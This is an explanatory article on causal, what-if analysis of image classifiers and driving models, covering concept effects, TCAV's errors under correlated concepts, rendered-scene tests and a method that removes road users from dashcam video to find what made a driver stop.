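# Counterfactual and Interventional Questions About Image Classifiers

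## What it means to ask what a vision model would have done

An image classifier is a model that takes a picture and returns a score for each of a set of labels. In a driving system, the labels might include "stop" and "turn right". Suppose the car's camera photographs a junction with a pedestrian on the crossing, and the "turn right" score is too low for the car to turn. Whether the model would have output "turn right" if the pedestrian had not been there is a counterfactual question. Such questions are about what the model would have output for a particular picture if one thing in it had been different and the rest had stayed the same. An interventional question is about averages, such as how much the "turn right" score changes on average over many junctions when someone puts a pedestrian into every picture, regardless of what the picture would otherwise have contained. Researchers use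 both kinds of question to find errors in classifiers, and to find out whether a model's outputs depend on a person's sex, age or skin colour when they should not.

Asking what a vision model would have done involves two steps. A camera turns a scene into an image, which for a computer is an array of numbers, and the classifier turns the image into scores. Let $c$ stand for a property of the scene that people can name, such as the presence of a pedestrian on the crossing (the literature calls this a concept), and let $u$ stand for every other detail, such as the wet asphalt and the low sun. The image is then $x = g(c, u)$ and the output is $f(x)$. Anyone who has the model can run $f$ on any image as often as they like. Causal questions rarely allow such repetition. For example, nobody can give a patient the same headache again and withhold the aspirin. But nobody has $g$, so to find out what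 the model would have done without the pedestrian, someone must first produce the counterfactual image, the altered picture on which the model will run. Most problems arise in producing that image.

### Pixels and properties

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), by a team in the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, describes a vision system that fails to detect a pedestrian. A useful explanation would be that the system would have detected the same pedestrian in brighter clothing. But its inputs are pixels, and no pixel represents a coat. Raising the brightness values in that region may produce a brighter coat or a glowing smear, and the system's response to a smear is poor evidence of how it would respond to a brighter coat. Druce and colleagues warn that people who alter pixels and then reason about clothes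 reach misleading conclusions. They instead fitted a separate causal model whose variables were things a person could name, which in this example would be the pedestrian's height, clothing colour and position.

People nearly always ask about everyday things, such as coats. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that after an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the natural question for a non-expert was whether the car had failed to recognise the person in front of it.

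Even "no pedestrian" doesn't fully specify the altered scene. The pedestrian's shadow should go too. The pedestrian also hid something, perhaps a bollard or a red light, and the photograph doesn't show which. A van that had stopped for the pedestrian would presumably have driven on. Lopez-Paz (2016), in *From Dependence to Causation*, illustrates such dependencies with a car on a bridge. Removing the car can leave the bridge and the river as they were, but removing the bridge leaves the car floating in the air.

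Whether the van should move depends on the question. If the question is whether the pedestrian's figure lowered the score, the van should stay where it is, because moving it would change two things at once. If the question is what the car would have done had that person stayed at home that morning, the van should move too, and working out where requires knowledge of how traffic behaves. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) treats a related case, in which the car carrying the camera takes a different path from the recorded one. In the recorded drive, a red car emerges from a side street. It would also have emerged if the camera car had taken the other path, but a prediction made from the earlier frames alone leaves it out. The exact answer was available only because a simulator can run the same scene twice.

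"The rest stayed as it was" is also vaguer than it sounds. In *Pearl Causal Hierarchy on Image Data*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2022) showed three ways of editing a photograph of a cake into a pistachio cake. One result kept the wooden serving plate and the viewpoint but looked the least like pistachio. Another had pieces of pistachio on top, but also new crockery and a different camera angle. They concluded that none of the three was ideal, since each rests on a different idea of what "same" covers.

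Researchers make most of these pictures with generative models or inpainting. A generative model learns to produce realistic pictures, often from a short list of numbers called a latent code, and changing those numbers changes the picture. Inpainting makes an object disappear by filling a marked region of a picture with plausible background. Both methods introduce a second model with its own biases. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that using a generative model makes it hard to tell whether an altered picture reflects the classifier, what the generator learned about normal images, or quirks of the search. This objection applies to much of the work on real photographs.

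### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Writers on causality, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sort questions into three levels. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) labels them seeing, doing and imagining. For the junction, with $C = 0$ meaning "no pedestrian", the three levels are as follows.

One finds associations by sorting existing photographs. For example, $E[f(X) \mid C = 0]$ is the average "turn right" score among photographs that happen to have no pedestrian.

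Interventions are written with the do-operator. $E[f(X) \mid do(C = 0)]$ is the average score over all scenes after any pedestrians have been removed. Conditioning on $C = 0$ instead averages over only the scenes that already had no pedestrians. Lopez-Paz gives a simple example of how the two can differ. Draw a random number $z$ that averages zero, set $x = 5z$, and set $y = x + 5z$. In cases where $x$ happens to equal 1, $y$ equals 2, because $5z$ must also be 1. If we instead set $x$ to 1 ourselves, $x$ no longer depends on $z$, and $y$ averages 1. The extra 1 in the first answer comes from $z$, which affects both $x$ and $y$. This is an example of confounding, in which an observer attributes the effect of one variable to another because the two occur together in the data.

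A counterfactual concerns a single case that has already occurred. If $x_{C \leftarrow 0}$ is the same photograph with the pedestrian removed and the details $u$ held fixed, the model would have output $f(x_{C \leftarrow 0})$. Zečević and colleagues illustrate the difference between an intervention and a counterfactual with a photograph of a corgi on a lawn and the instruction to add a red apple. Any picture with a corgi and an apple satisfies the intervention, and their example has a different dog on a different background. The counterfactual picture has the same dog in the same pose on the same grass, with an apple in front of it. It is the member of the set of intervened pictures that matches the original in everything except the requested change. This distinction differs from common usage in computer vision, where people tend to think of any edit to an image as an intervention.

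Answers at the higher of these levels determine the answers at the lower ones, but not the reverse. Someone who can answer every counterfactual question about the junctions can average those answers to get the interventional one. But someone with only ordinary photographs, however many, can't work out what an intervention would do without also knowing something about what causes what.

### An invented example

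In this example with made-up numbers, a classifier outputs "turn right" when its score for that label exceeds 0.5. Someone edits the pedestrian out of each of five photographs of junctions and runs the classifier on the original and edited versions.

| Picture | Setting | Score with pedestrian | Score without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | city centre | 0.35 | 0.62 | +0.27 |
| 2 | city centre | 0.14 | 0.20 | +0.06 |
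| 3 | city centre | 0.42 | 0.48 | +0.06 |
| 4 | city centre | 0.29 | 0.30 | +0.01 |
| 5 | suburb | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| Average | | 0.38 | 0.48 | +0.10 |

The counterfactual answer is yes for picture 1, where the model would have answered "turn right" without the pedestrian, and no for picture 4, where the pedestrian had little effect. The average change of 0.10 estimates the interventional effect, but all five scenes originally had a pedestrian. A full answer would also require adding pedestrians to empty junctions.

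Now suppose an analyst compares ordinary, unedited photographs. In this invented example, city-centre junctions average a score of 0.30 with a pedestrian and 0.40 without, and suburban junctions average 0.70 and 0.80, so a pedestrian lowers the score by 0.10 in both settings. But nine in ten photographs with a pedestrian come from city centres, compared with two in ten of those without. The photographs with pedestrians therefore average $0.9 \times 0.30 + 0.1 \times 0.70 = 0.34$, and the rest average $0.2 \times 0.40 + 0.8 \times 0.80 = 0.72$. The gap is 0.38, almost four times the true effect. The analyst has attributed the gap to the pedestrian, but most of it comes from the city-centre setting, with its traffic and lights.

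### Fixing the change or fixing the answer

The question about the pedestrian is a what-if question, which specifies a change and asks what the output would be. In *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, Parafita and Vitrià (2019) ask how a classifier's prediction for a face it labelled a woman's would have changed if the face had had a beard. More recently, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) tests driving models that write out a reason before they plan a path. It removes the object that the model gave as its reason and runs the model again.

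One can also fix the output and search for the change. What is the smallest meaningful alteration to this picture after which the model answers "turn right"? When somebody shows the result of such a search to a person as an account of the decision, it is a counterfactual explanation. The general recipe for a smallest-change question is

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \; \ell\big(f(x'), y'\big) + \lambda \, d(x, x').$$

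Here $y'$ is the target label and $x'$ a candidate picture. The loss $\ell$ is large while the classifier's output is far from the target, $d$ measures how far the candidate has moved from the original $x$, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. If $\lambda$ is high, the picture hardly changes and the label may not flip. Lowering it makes the label flip, but the picture may then have little in common with the original. *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (2023) explains that gradient descent can solve the problem when the classifier's gradients are available, by adjusting the candidate a little at a time to lower the sum.

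The formula goes back to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which was concerned more with loan applicants than with photographs. Their version makes the same trade-off but weights the loss instead of the distance, raising the weight until the prediction is close enough to the target. They also showed that the result depends heavily on the choice of $d$. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, then looked for the smallest change that would bring a student up to an average prediction. For one black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28.0, plain squared distance gave a white student with a grade average of 5.3, well outside the expected range, and an exam score of 28.9. With the same network, scaling each variable by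 its spread in the data gave a white student with a grade average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4.

The choice is even harder for images, because pixel distance bears little relation to what people notice. The smallest change by this measure that flips the label is often invisible, and researchers call the result an adversarial example. The word "meaningful" is in the question to exclude such changes.

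The usual score for these methods is the flip rate, the share of altered pictures for which the classifier gives the target label. A survey, *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), lists a closely related measure called "validity". Removing the pedestrian in the invented table flips one of the four pictures that began below 0.5, a rate of 25%. Methods that search for a flip score much higher, as expected. On a classifier that decides between driving forward and stopping, *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports rates from 81.8% for its own method to 99.9% for a competing one. Its own method also altered most of each picture, a fault that the flip rate does not measure. A high rate means that the search succeeded, but a method could score 100% by making changes that people can't see, so the rate is no evidence that a person would learn anything from the result.

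Parafita and Vitrià also object that the search for a smallest change may alter several things together, some of them only because they make another, more influential change look likelier. If the altered image of the junction has no pedestrian and also a greener light, a viewer cannot tell which of the two changed the model's answer. It is sensible to treat the result as a suggestion and ask a what-if question about each change separately.

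### What the questions are for, and why a heat map will not do

Answers to counterfactual questions can help engineers debug a classifier by showing them what to fix. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that mistakes a round red postbox for a red light. The explanation is that the car would not have mistaken a square red postbox for one, which suggests what pictures were missing from the training data. Such errors often come from a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label describes. Kaddour and colleagues give the example of birds in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The bird pictures tend to include trees and boughs, and classifiers trained on ImageNet are more likely to misclassify the same object against another background.

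Tests for bias in image classifiers can follow the design of an older experiment. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, recalls that university staff judged applications for a laboratory manager's job that were identical except for the name, "John" or "Jennifer", and favoured John. A change of apparent sex is harder to isolate in a photograph because it alters pixels all over the picture, so the tester has to show that nothing else important changed.

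Wachter and colleagues caution that if the smallest change that reverses a decision includes the person's race, then the person's treatment depended on race, but it may still have depended on race if the change leaves race alone, because the search finds only some of the factors that affect the decision. To detect systematic bias, they prefer statistics over many cases, which favours the interventional question.

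The familiar alternative is a heat map, which colours a picture's pixels by their importance to the output. At the junction, it might highlight the pedestrian, but the highlighted region holds a person, a coat and a strip of the crossing, and the map does not separate them. Nor does it reliably show what would happen to the output if they changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this second limitation for a class of methods that includes two of the most popular, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. These methods are "complete", meaning that their importance values must add up to the difference between the model's output for the picture and its average output over some baseline, such as an all-black image.

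Suppose a model with a single input outputs 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the input's present value. A complete attribution method must assign the input an importance of 0.5, whether the output is still climbing or has passed its peak and is falling. Users therefore cannot tell from this number whether a small increase in the input would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for models with many inputs, users generally can do no better than guess at such questions unless they can assume more about the model. The theorem concerns guarantees across all models in a rich class, so an attribution map may still be right about a particular model. But the methods also did badly in experiments on eight datasets that included images. Rerunning the model on changed inputs, many times if necessary, did better.

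Heat maps are still useful as a source of hypotheses. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied them on game-playing agents, which, unlike classifiers, choose a sequence of actions. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the map highlighted a gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for gaps. But when they mirrored the bricks, moving the gap to the other side, the highlight did not follow it. They also collected 46 claims about agents that other researchers had drawn from heat maps, of which three had been tested further.

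## Coloured bars and simulated scenes: when the altered image can be made exactly

Atrey, Clary and Jensen could mirror the bricks in Breakout because a program draws every frame of the game. They changed the program's state, and the program drew the new frame, so they didn't have to edit the image. Researchers have the same control over simple drawings made for an experiment and over scenes from a 3D renderer or driving simulator. In each case they have the function $g$ that turns a scene's properties into pixels, so they can produce the counterfactual image exactly and use it to check methods that only approximate it.

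### The Causal Concept Effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, put the interventional question into a formula. For a concept $C_0$ that is either present (1) or absent (0), the effect on a classifier $f$ is

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C_0, f) = E_g\big[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 1)\big] - E_g\big[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 0)\big],$$

where $I$ is the image. This is the expected output with the concept set to present minus the expected output with it set to absent. If the classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, the effect lies between −1 and 1. The subscript $g$ is there because the answer depends on how the pictures come about. Pasting one cut-out car onto every street photograph is a different process from cars turning up in traffic, and the two may give different effects.

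In their example, cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8 in the training photographs. If the classifier has still learned to recognise bicycles without relying on cars, editing out the cars does not change its "bicycle" score, so the effect of "car" is zero.

The definition rests on a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each property in terms of its causes and independent random terms:

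$$(C_0, \dots, C_k) = h(\epsilon_C), \qquad I = g(C_0, \dots, C_k, \epsilon_I).$$

Here $h$ generates the concepts, which may be correlated, and $g$ generates the picture from them. An intervention overwrites $C_0$ and leaves the other concepts and the random terms unchanged, so the definition assumes that one concept can change alone. Goyal and colleagues note that this may fail when concepts exclude one another, since one cannot add "night" and keep "midday". The definition also leaves out properties that change together for causal reasons, such as age and grey hair.

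In *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, Sarkar (2026) deliberately broke the assumption by making a version of a program that draws coloured shapes in which changing the drawing style also changed the object's size, by +30% for "rough" and −21% for "sketchy". Sarkar then computed an F-statistic for each property, which is higher when a model's error depends more on that property. When style did not affect size, F was 2.4 for style and 11.4 for size. When it did, F was 7.1 for style and 3.6 for size. Anyone who had only the second version of the program would conclude that style mattered more than size.

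### Recolouring the bars

The simplest experiment by Goyal and colleagues uses pictures of a single bar. The label is the bar's orientation, horizontal or vertical, and the concept is its colour, red or green. They can redraw any bar in the other colour at the same position and width, so every test picture has an exact counterfactual. They ran the classifier on both versions of each picture and averaged the differences in its outputs.

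When each colour was equally common in both classes, colour had zero effect on the network's prediction. They then made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. The network could now have used colour as a shortcut to the label, but the effect was still zero. With enough training data, it had learned to ignore colour and gave the same prediction whether a bar was red or green.

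Comparing average scores for red and green bars can suggest that colour affects a classifier even when it doesn't. If the two classes are the same size, 90% of red bars and 10% of green bars are horizontal, so a classifier that gets every bar right and ignores colour has an average "horizontal" score of 0.9 for red bars and 0.1 for green ones. The gap of 0.8 comes entirely from the data. In a milder version of the experiment, with red in 60% of horizontal and 40% of vertical bars, the same arithmetic predicts a gap of 0.20. Goyal and colleagues measured a gap of 0.21, while the exact effect of colour was 0.00.

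At 99% and 1% the network did use colour, and the exact effect was 0.58. Sorting the images by colour gave a gap of 1.00 between the averages. But a perfect classifier that ignored colour would have given a gap of 0.98, so it would be hard to tell from the gap whether the network used colour.

### Why TCAV gives colour the top score

On the 90% data, a popular method called TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, designed TCAV to measure how sensitive a network is to a concept without editing any pictures. A network processes a picture in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, its activations. The analyst collects examples of the concept (say, red things) and a set of random pictures, and fits a linear classifier that separates their activations in one layer. The direction $v$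 perpendicular to the boundary then stands for the concept. For each picture of a class, the analyst calculates the slope of the class score along $v$,

$$S = \nabla h(a) \cdot v,$$

where $a$ is the picture's activations and $h$ turns them into the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which $S$ is positive.

If most of the red examples are horizontal bars, the direction that separates them from other pictures may point partly towards "horizontal". Moving along it then raises the "horizontal" score, whether or not the network uses red. Goyal and colleagues say only that the correlation probably misled TCAV, but later work supports this explanation.

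In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues trained networks on drawings of coloured, textured shapes. In a dataset where all combinations were equally likely, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". In another dataset, where only triangles could be red, "red" also scored highly, although the label still depended only on stripes and shape. The network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues thought it was unlikely to be using red. Recolouring the triangles would have tested this more directly. They also found that the "red" and "triangle" directions became more similar as the association between red and triangles strengthened, and were nearly identical when the two always occurred together.

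TCAV also counts only the sign of the slope, not its size. If redness raised the "horizontal" score by a millionth in every picture, TCAV would give 1.0, though recolouring would have almost no effect. The TCAV score and the effect are also on different scales, because Kim and colleagues treat a TCAV score of 0.5, not 0, as the score of a concept unrelated to the class. It is therefore fair to fault TCAV for giving 1.0 where the effect was zero, but not for giving 1.00 where the exact effect is 0.58.

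The same fault appears with photographs. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) inserted an artificial microscope lens into skin photographs and examined a network whose training pictures had never contained one. As the lens appeared more often with melanoma in the pictures used to examine the network, a linear probe, which measures how well a concept can be read from the activations, gave the lens up to 12% of the total importance. Scores based on concept directions also stayed high. The network might react to the lens, but it can't have learned it as a sign of melanoma. The paper's own method, which considers all the concepts and the label together, gave the lens less than 1%.

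### Replacing the exact edit with a generative model

The program that generates the pictures is rarely available, so Goyal and colleagues trained a substitute for $g$ on the classifier's training pictures. They used a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative model with an encoder that turns a picture into a probability distribution over latent codes and a decoder that turns a code back into a picture. The model is "conditional" because both parts also receive labels, here the class and the concept.

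The decoder-only estimate starts from a random code. The decoder draws two pictures from that code and the same class label, one with the concept and one without, and the classifier scores both. The estimated effect is the average difference in score over many codes. The encoder-decoder estimate starts from a real picture. The encoder infers its code, the decoder redraws it with the concept flipped, and the estimate compares the classifier's scores for the redrawn and original pictures. This version can be used to answer a counterfactual question about one picture. In one example, a classifier was trained on data where 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. It gave a face with glasses a "woman" score of 0.88, and the same face without them a score of 0.40.

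The autoencoder can learn the same confounding as other models trained on the data, and might draw a car whenever the label specifies a bicycle. So Goyal and colleagues checked it on pictures for which they could calculate the exact effect. Besides using the coloured bars, they pasted a cut-out object onto photographs of bathrooms and showers, which classifiers easily confuse. The table gives some of their results, rounded to two decimals. The bias column gives the share of pictures in each class that have the concept (red, or the pasted object).

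| Pictures | Bias | Exact effect | Decoder-only | Encoder-decoder | Sorting by concept | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bathroom / shower | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Bathroom / shower | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
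| Bathroom / shower | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

The decoder-only estimate was always within about 0.06 of the true value. The encoder-decoder estimate was often only half the true value, and in one case it was 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39. An engineer who relied on that figure would have missed the classifier's heavy dependence on colour. Goyal and colleagues don't explain the shortfall. The latent code may already contain the colour, and the decoder may rely on the code more than on the flipped label, in which case the redrawn picture would barely change.

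On handwritten digits with a colour bias, both estimates came within 0.005 of the exact effects, which ranged from 0.058 to 0.094. On real faces no exact effect was available, so the reference for blond hair came from pictures made by another generative model, StarGAN. The encoder-decoder estimate was closer, within 0.01 of the reference. But two generative models can agree and both be wrong, so this agreement is weaker evidence than the failure on the bars.

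They also proposed two checks for when the truth is unknown. Changing the class label should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless random label should have almost none. On the coloured digits, the effect was 0.152 for the class label, out of a maximum of 0.2, and 0.003 for the random label. They reported the checks only for the digits, where the estimates were already good, so it is unclear whether the checks would have caught the 0.04.

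### Rendered objects and rebuilt scenes

A 3D renderer allows exact edits to much more complex images. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built *3DB*, a tool that places 3D models of objects in rendered scenes and varies properties such as background, pose, distance and surface texture. They used it on ResNet-18, a standard network trained on ImageNet, with 3D models of 16 kinds of object.

Accuracy depended heavily on the background. Average accuracy on a scene called "gray pier" was a fifth of that on "factory yard". For a coffee mug rendered in 408 settings, accuracy was highest against skies, fields and mountains, and lowest in indoor and city scenes, where mugs are usually found. Leclerc and colleagues attributed this to clutter, since accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose. The effect of zoom also depended on the background. The network was generally good at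 recognising an orange at double zoom but failed against one sunlit mountain scene, and averaging over backgrounds would have hidden that failure.

Covering objects in animal skins cut the network's accuracy by 90–95% on pictures it had classified correctly, and it tended to classify the altered objects by skin rather than shape.

The network's accuracy on the mug dropped when the inside was visible. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, and suspected that the network relied on the coffee. So they filled the rendered mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee, keeping the viewpoint fixed. The prediction stayed the same across all the mixtures for only 20.7% of viewpoints. Coffee made "coffee mug" most likely, while adding water shifted predictions towards "bucket".

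The mug results call for caution because, even in an easy pose on a white background, the network recognised the rendered mug only 13.4% of the time, compared with 42.0% for ImageNet's photographs of mugs. The liquid experiment shows exactly how the network responds to this rendered mug, but the network evidently does not respond to it as it would to a typical mug.

Leclerc and colleagues tested whether their results held outside the renderer. They obtained a 3D model of a real studio room and chose ten renderings of each object in it, five that the network had classified correctly and five that it had not. They then arranged the real objects to match, using a phone app to line up the view, and photographed them. The network was right on both the rendering and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases. Agreement was lower for metallic objects such as the hammer and the drill.

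That is good evidence for failures due to pose and placement, which they varied in the room, but they did not photograph mugs of milk or hammers in zebra skin. A what-if answer also depends on two pictures. If disagreements occur independently, 85% agreement per picture means that both pictures match about 72% of the time.

### Running the same drive again

Driving simulators can make exact changes to moving scenes. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, the source of the earlier red car example, uses them to test world models, which are generative models that predict video of the road ahead. The test is whether a model can predict what the camera would have recorded if the car had braked or accelerated instead. This question is about the world rather than a classifier's decision, so the benchmark tests a learned substitute for $g$, whereas the bars and the mug tested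 $f$.

The benchmark has 186 cases in CARLA, an open driving simulator. For each, the researchers ran the same scene three times. One run is the recorded drive, with an event such as the red car's appearance. Another has the camera car take the alternative action while everything else repeats, which gives the true answer $P$. The last has the alternative action but no event, and gives a reference $U$. If $\Delta(Y)$ is a video's similarity to $P$ minus its similarity to $U$, the score of a predicted video $\hat{Y}$ is

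$$\mathrm{Rec}(\hat{Y}) = \frac{\Delta(\hat{Y}) - \Delta(U)}{\Delta(P) - \Delta(U)}.$$

A score of 1 means that the video matches the truth, 0 that it matches the drive without the event, and 0.5 that it is equally similar to both. Given only the frames before the event and the new action, the world models Vista and DrivingWorld scored 0.38 and 0.31, respectively. Their videos were fluent, but closer to the drive without the event than to the truth.

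The researchers then used the recorded frames of the event. They estimated the distance of each pixel, moved the pixels to where they would appear from the new camera position, and had the world model fill the gaps. Scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. Nearly all of the gain came from the moved pixels, which scored 0.68 and 0.67 before the models filled anything in. Using pixels from half a second too early brought little or no gain on Vista and a modest one on DrivingWorld.

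Neither model had been trained on CARLA's graphics, which may have lowered their scores. But better graphics would not help a model predict a car that has not yet come into view. A more serious restriction is that all other traffic follows a script. The predictions cover only one second, so other drivers would have little time to react. Over a longer period, a pedestrian might stop or walk on depending on what the car did, and replaying the recorded behaviour would give the wrong answer.

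### From exact pictures to photographs

Cases where the altered image can be made exactly are most useful for refuting a method. One network that ignores colour but still gets a TCAV score of 1.0 shows that a high score doesn't prove the network uses the concept. Success in these cases is harder to generalise. The encoder-decoder estimate was accurate on coloured digits but badly wrong on bars, and both kinds of image are simpler than street scenes.

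An exact edit can also produce a picture unlike any in the classifier's training data, and that difference may itself affect the output. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) addresses this with a dataset of 50 invented bird species whose beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails can be removed exactly. Its training pictures include birds with missing parts, so that a bird without a beak isn't unusual when it appears in a test. Someone testing a classifier that has already been trained usually can't add such pictures to its training data.

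The method of editing can matter as well. In *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about pictures to name physical errors in rendered scenes, such as a shadow pointing the wrong way. They could produce that error by moving the light or by copying in a shadow from another rendering, but the models saw only one of these methods in training. On new scenes made with the training methods, one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, scored 64.0% on a measure that averages performance over the error types. It scored 40.8% on the same errors made by the other methods, so part of what it had learned was how the pictures were made. A classifier trained only on photographs cannot have learned the traces these editing methods leave, but it may still react to them.

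Some evidence suggests that results on artificial pictures track results on real ones. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes image generators recreating 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears. A network could easily tell the copies from the originals, yet error on the two sets was strongly related, with an $r^2$ of up to 0.92. However, this result concerns overall error, and two classifiers with the same overall error can respond differently when someone removes a pedestrian from a scene.

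Scores on rendered images can also be a much poorer guide to scores on real ones. In a 2019 contest to estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation, entrants trained on rendered images. According to *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026), the top ten entries' scores were between 2.7 and 40 times worse on real photographs of a mock-up than on rendered images. The winner's score was 40 times worse, and the runner-up's was 5.3 times worse.

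## A stop-or-go driving model with the pedestrian removed

Researchers can rerun a simulated drive without the pedestrian, but not a real one. In *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, Li, Chan and Chen (2020) tried to find out from recordings alone which vehicle or pedestrian had made a driver stop. Working with Honda's US research institute, they trained a network to predict from about a second of dashcam video whether the driver would stop or go. They then removed the vehicles and pedestrians from the video one at a time and reran the network after each removal.

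They wanted a driver-assistance system that could point out hazards. Training a network to recognise hazards directly would have required people to mark the hazard in many thousands of frames, but this method needed only a "go" or "stop" label for each frame. The labels came from a Honda dataset of 104 hours of ordinary driving. "Stop" also covered yielding and swerving, so a driver who steered around a parked van counted as having stopped.

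### Removing one road user at a time

An object detector first finds the vehicles and pedestrians in each frame, and a tracker links the detections of the same object across frames. The driving model then computes two kinds of summary, each a list of numbers. One, $h_e$, summarises the whole scene, and the others, $h_1, \dots, h_N$, summarise the $N$ tracked objects. The model combines them as

$$g = h_e \oplus \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i,$$

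where $\oplus$ means placing one list after the other. The last layers turn $g$ into a "go" score and a "stop" score.

A pedestrian affects both parts of $g$, so removing one takes two steps. The program masks the pedestrian's box in every frame, which changes $h_e$, and drops the pedestrian's own summary from the average. It then reruns the model and records the new "go" score, $s_k$ for object $k$. After doing this for every object, it names as the cause the one whose removal gave the highest "go" score:

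$$k^{*} = \arg\max_k \, s_k.$$

Each removal tests a what-if question, and the last step ranks the results. The program always reports a cause, even when no removal would have changed the output to "go". This happens, for example, if the "go" score starts at 0.10 and no removal raises it above 0.12.

Masking a box is harder than it sounds, because a convolutional network needs a number at every pixel. Such a network slides a small window over the picture and computes a weighted sum of the pixels in it. If someone paints the pedestrian black, the black pixels enter the sum like any others. Li and colleagues replaced the ordinary layers with partial convolutions, which other researchers had developed for inpainting. A partial convolution also receives a mask $M$, which is 0 inside the removed box and 1 elsewhere. For a window of $n$ pixels $x_i$ with weights $w_i$ and a constant $b$, its output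 is

$$y = \frac{n}{\sum_i M_i}\sum_{i} w_i M_i x_i + b.$$

If the mask hides three pixels of a nine-pixel window, the layer sums over the other six and multiplies the result by 9/6 to compensate. If the mask hides all nine, the output is zero and that position stays missing. Any position whose window contained at least one visible pixel counts as visible in the next layer, so the hole shrinks with each layer as information from its surroundings fills it. This filling happens in the network's internal activations, and the network never produces an edited picture.

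Li and colleagues also removed objects during training, masking one road user at random in "go" scenes and keeping the label "go". They reasoned that a driver who crossed a junction with a pedestrian on the pavement would also have crossed it without one. They didn't alter "stop" scenes, because a random removal might take away what made the driver stop. Even when the cause is known, removing it doesn't guarantee that the driver would have gone.

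This training may have taught the network to treat the mask itself as a sign of "go", because every masked training video had that label. Any removal would then raise the "go" score, and a large mask might raise it more than a small one, which would favour large, nearby objects. Li and colleagues don't report testing for this, but masking patches of empty road in "stop" scenes would be a simple check.

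### Results, and what they measure

The test set had 630 frames in four kinds of scene. A prediction counted as correct if the chosen object's box overlapped the annotated one by more than 0.5, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The plain network in this table had ordinary convolutions, no object summaries and no removals during training.

| Reason for stopping | Test frames | Plain network | Full method |
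|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing vehicle | 311 | 36.0% | 49.2% |
| Crossing pedestrian | 84 | 20.2% | 35.7% |
| Parked vehicle | 136 | 36.8% | 47.1% |
| Congestion | 99 | 87.9% | 92.9% |

For crossing pedestrians, the share of correct frames rose from 20.2% (17 frames) to 35.7% (30 frames). With so few frames, the 95% confidence interval around 35.7% runs from about 26% to 46%, even if the frames are independent. The full method still identified the wrong object in almost two thirds of the pedestrian scenes.

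Most of the improvement came from removing objects during training. Without that step, the same model scored 39.9% for crossing vehicles, 27.4% for pedestrians, 31.6% for parked vehicles and 91.9% for congestion. A simpler version that masked the object in the picture itself scored highest for congestion, at 94.9%. Li and colleagues suggest that the method of masking matters little there because the vehicle causing the stop is so large and close.

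They also compared their method with others on a stricter measure, the average accuracy over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. For pedestrians, choosing an object at random scored 7.1%, and choosing the one that a separate network predicted a driver would look at scored 8.9%. An earlier method, which shortlists objects with a heat map and then masks each in turn, scored 21.5%, and their full method scored 27.0%. For crossing vehicles, the earlier method was almost as good, at 41.9% against 43.0%.

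The annotations came from people watching the recordings. The follow-up study, *DROID* (Li, Chan and Chen, 2021), reports that the dataset already gave a reason for each stop, such as "crossing vehicle". Two annotators then marked the closest object of that type, and a third person checked that they agreed. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with people's judgement of what made the human driver stop, not whether the method found what made the network output "stop".

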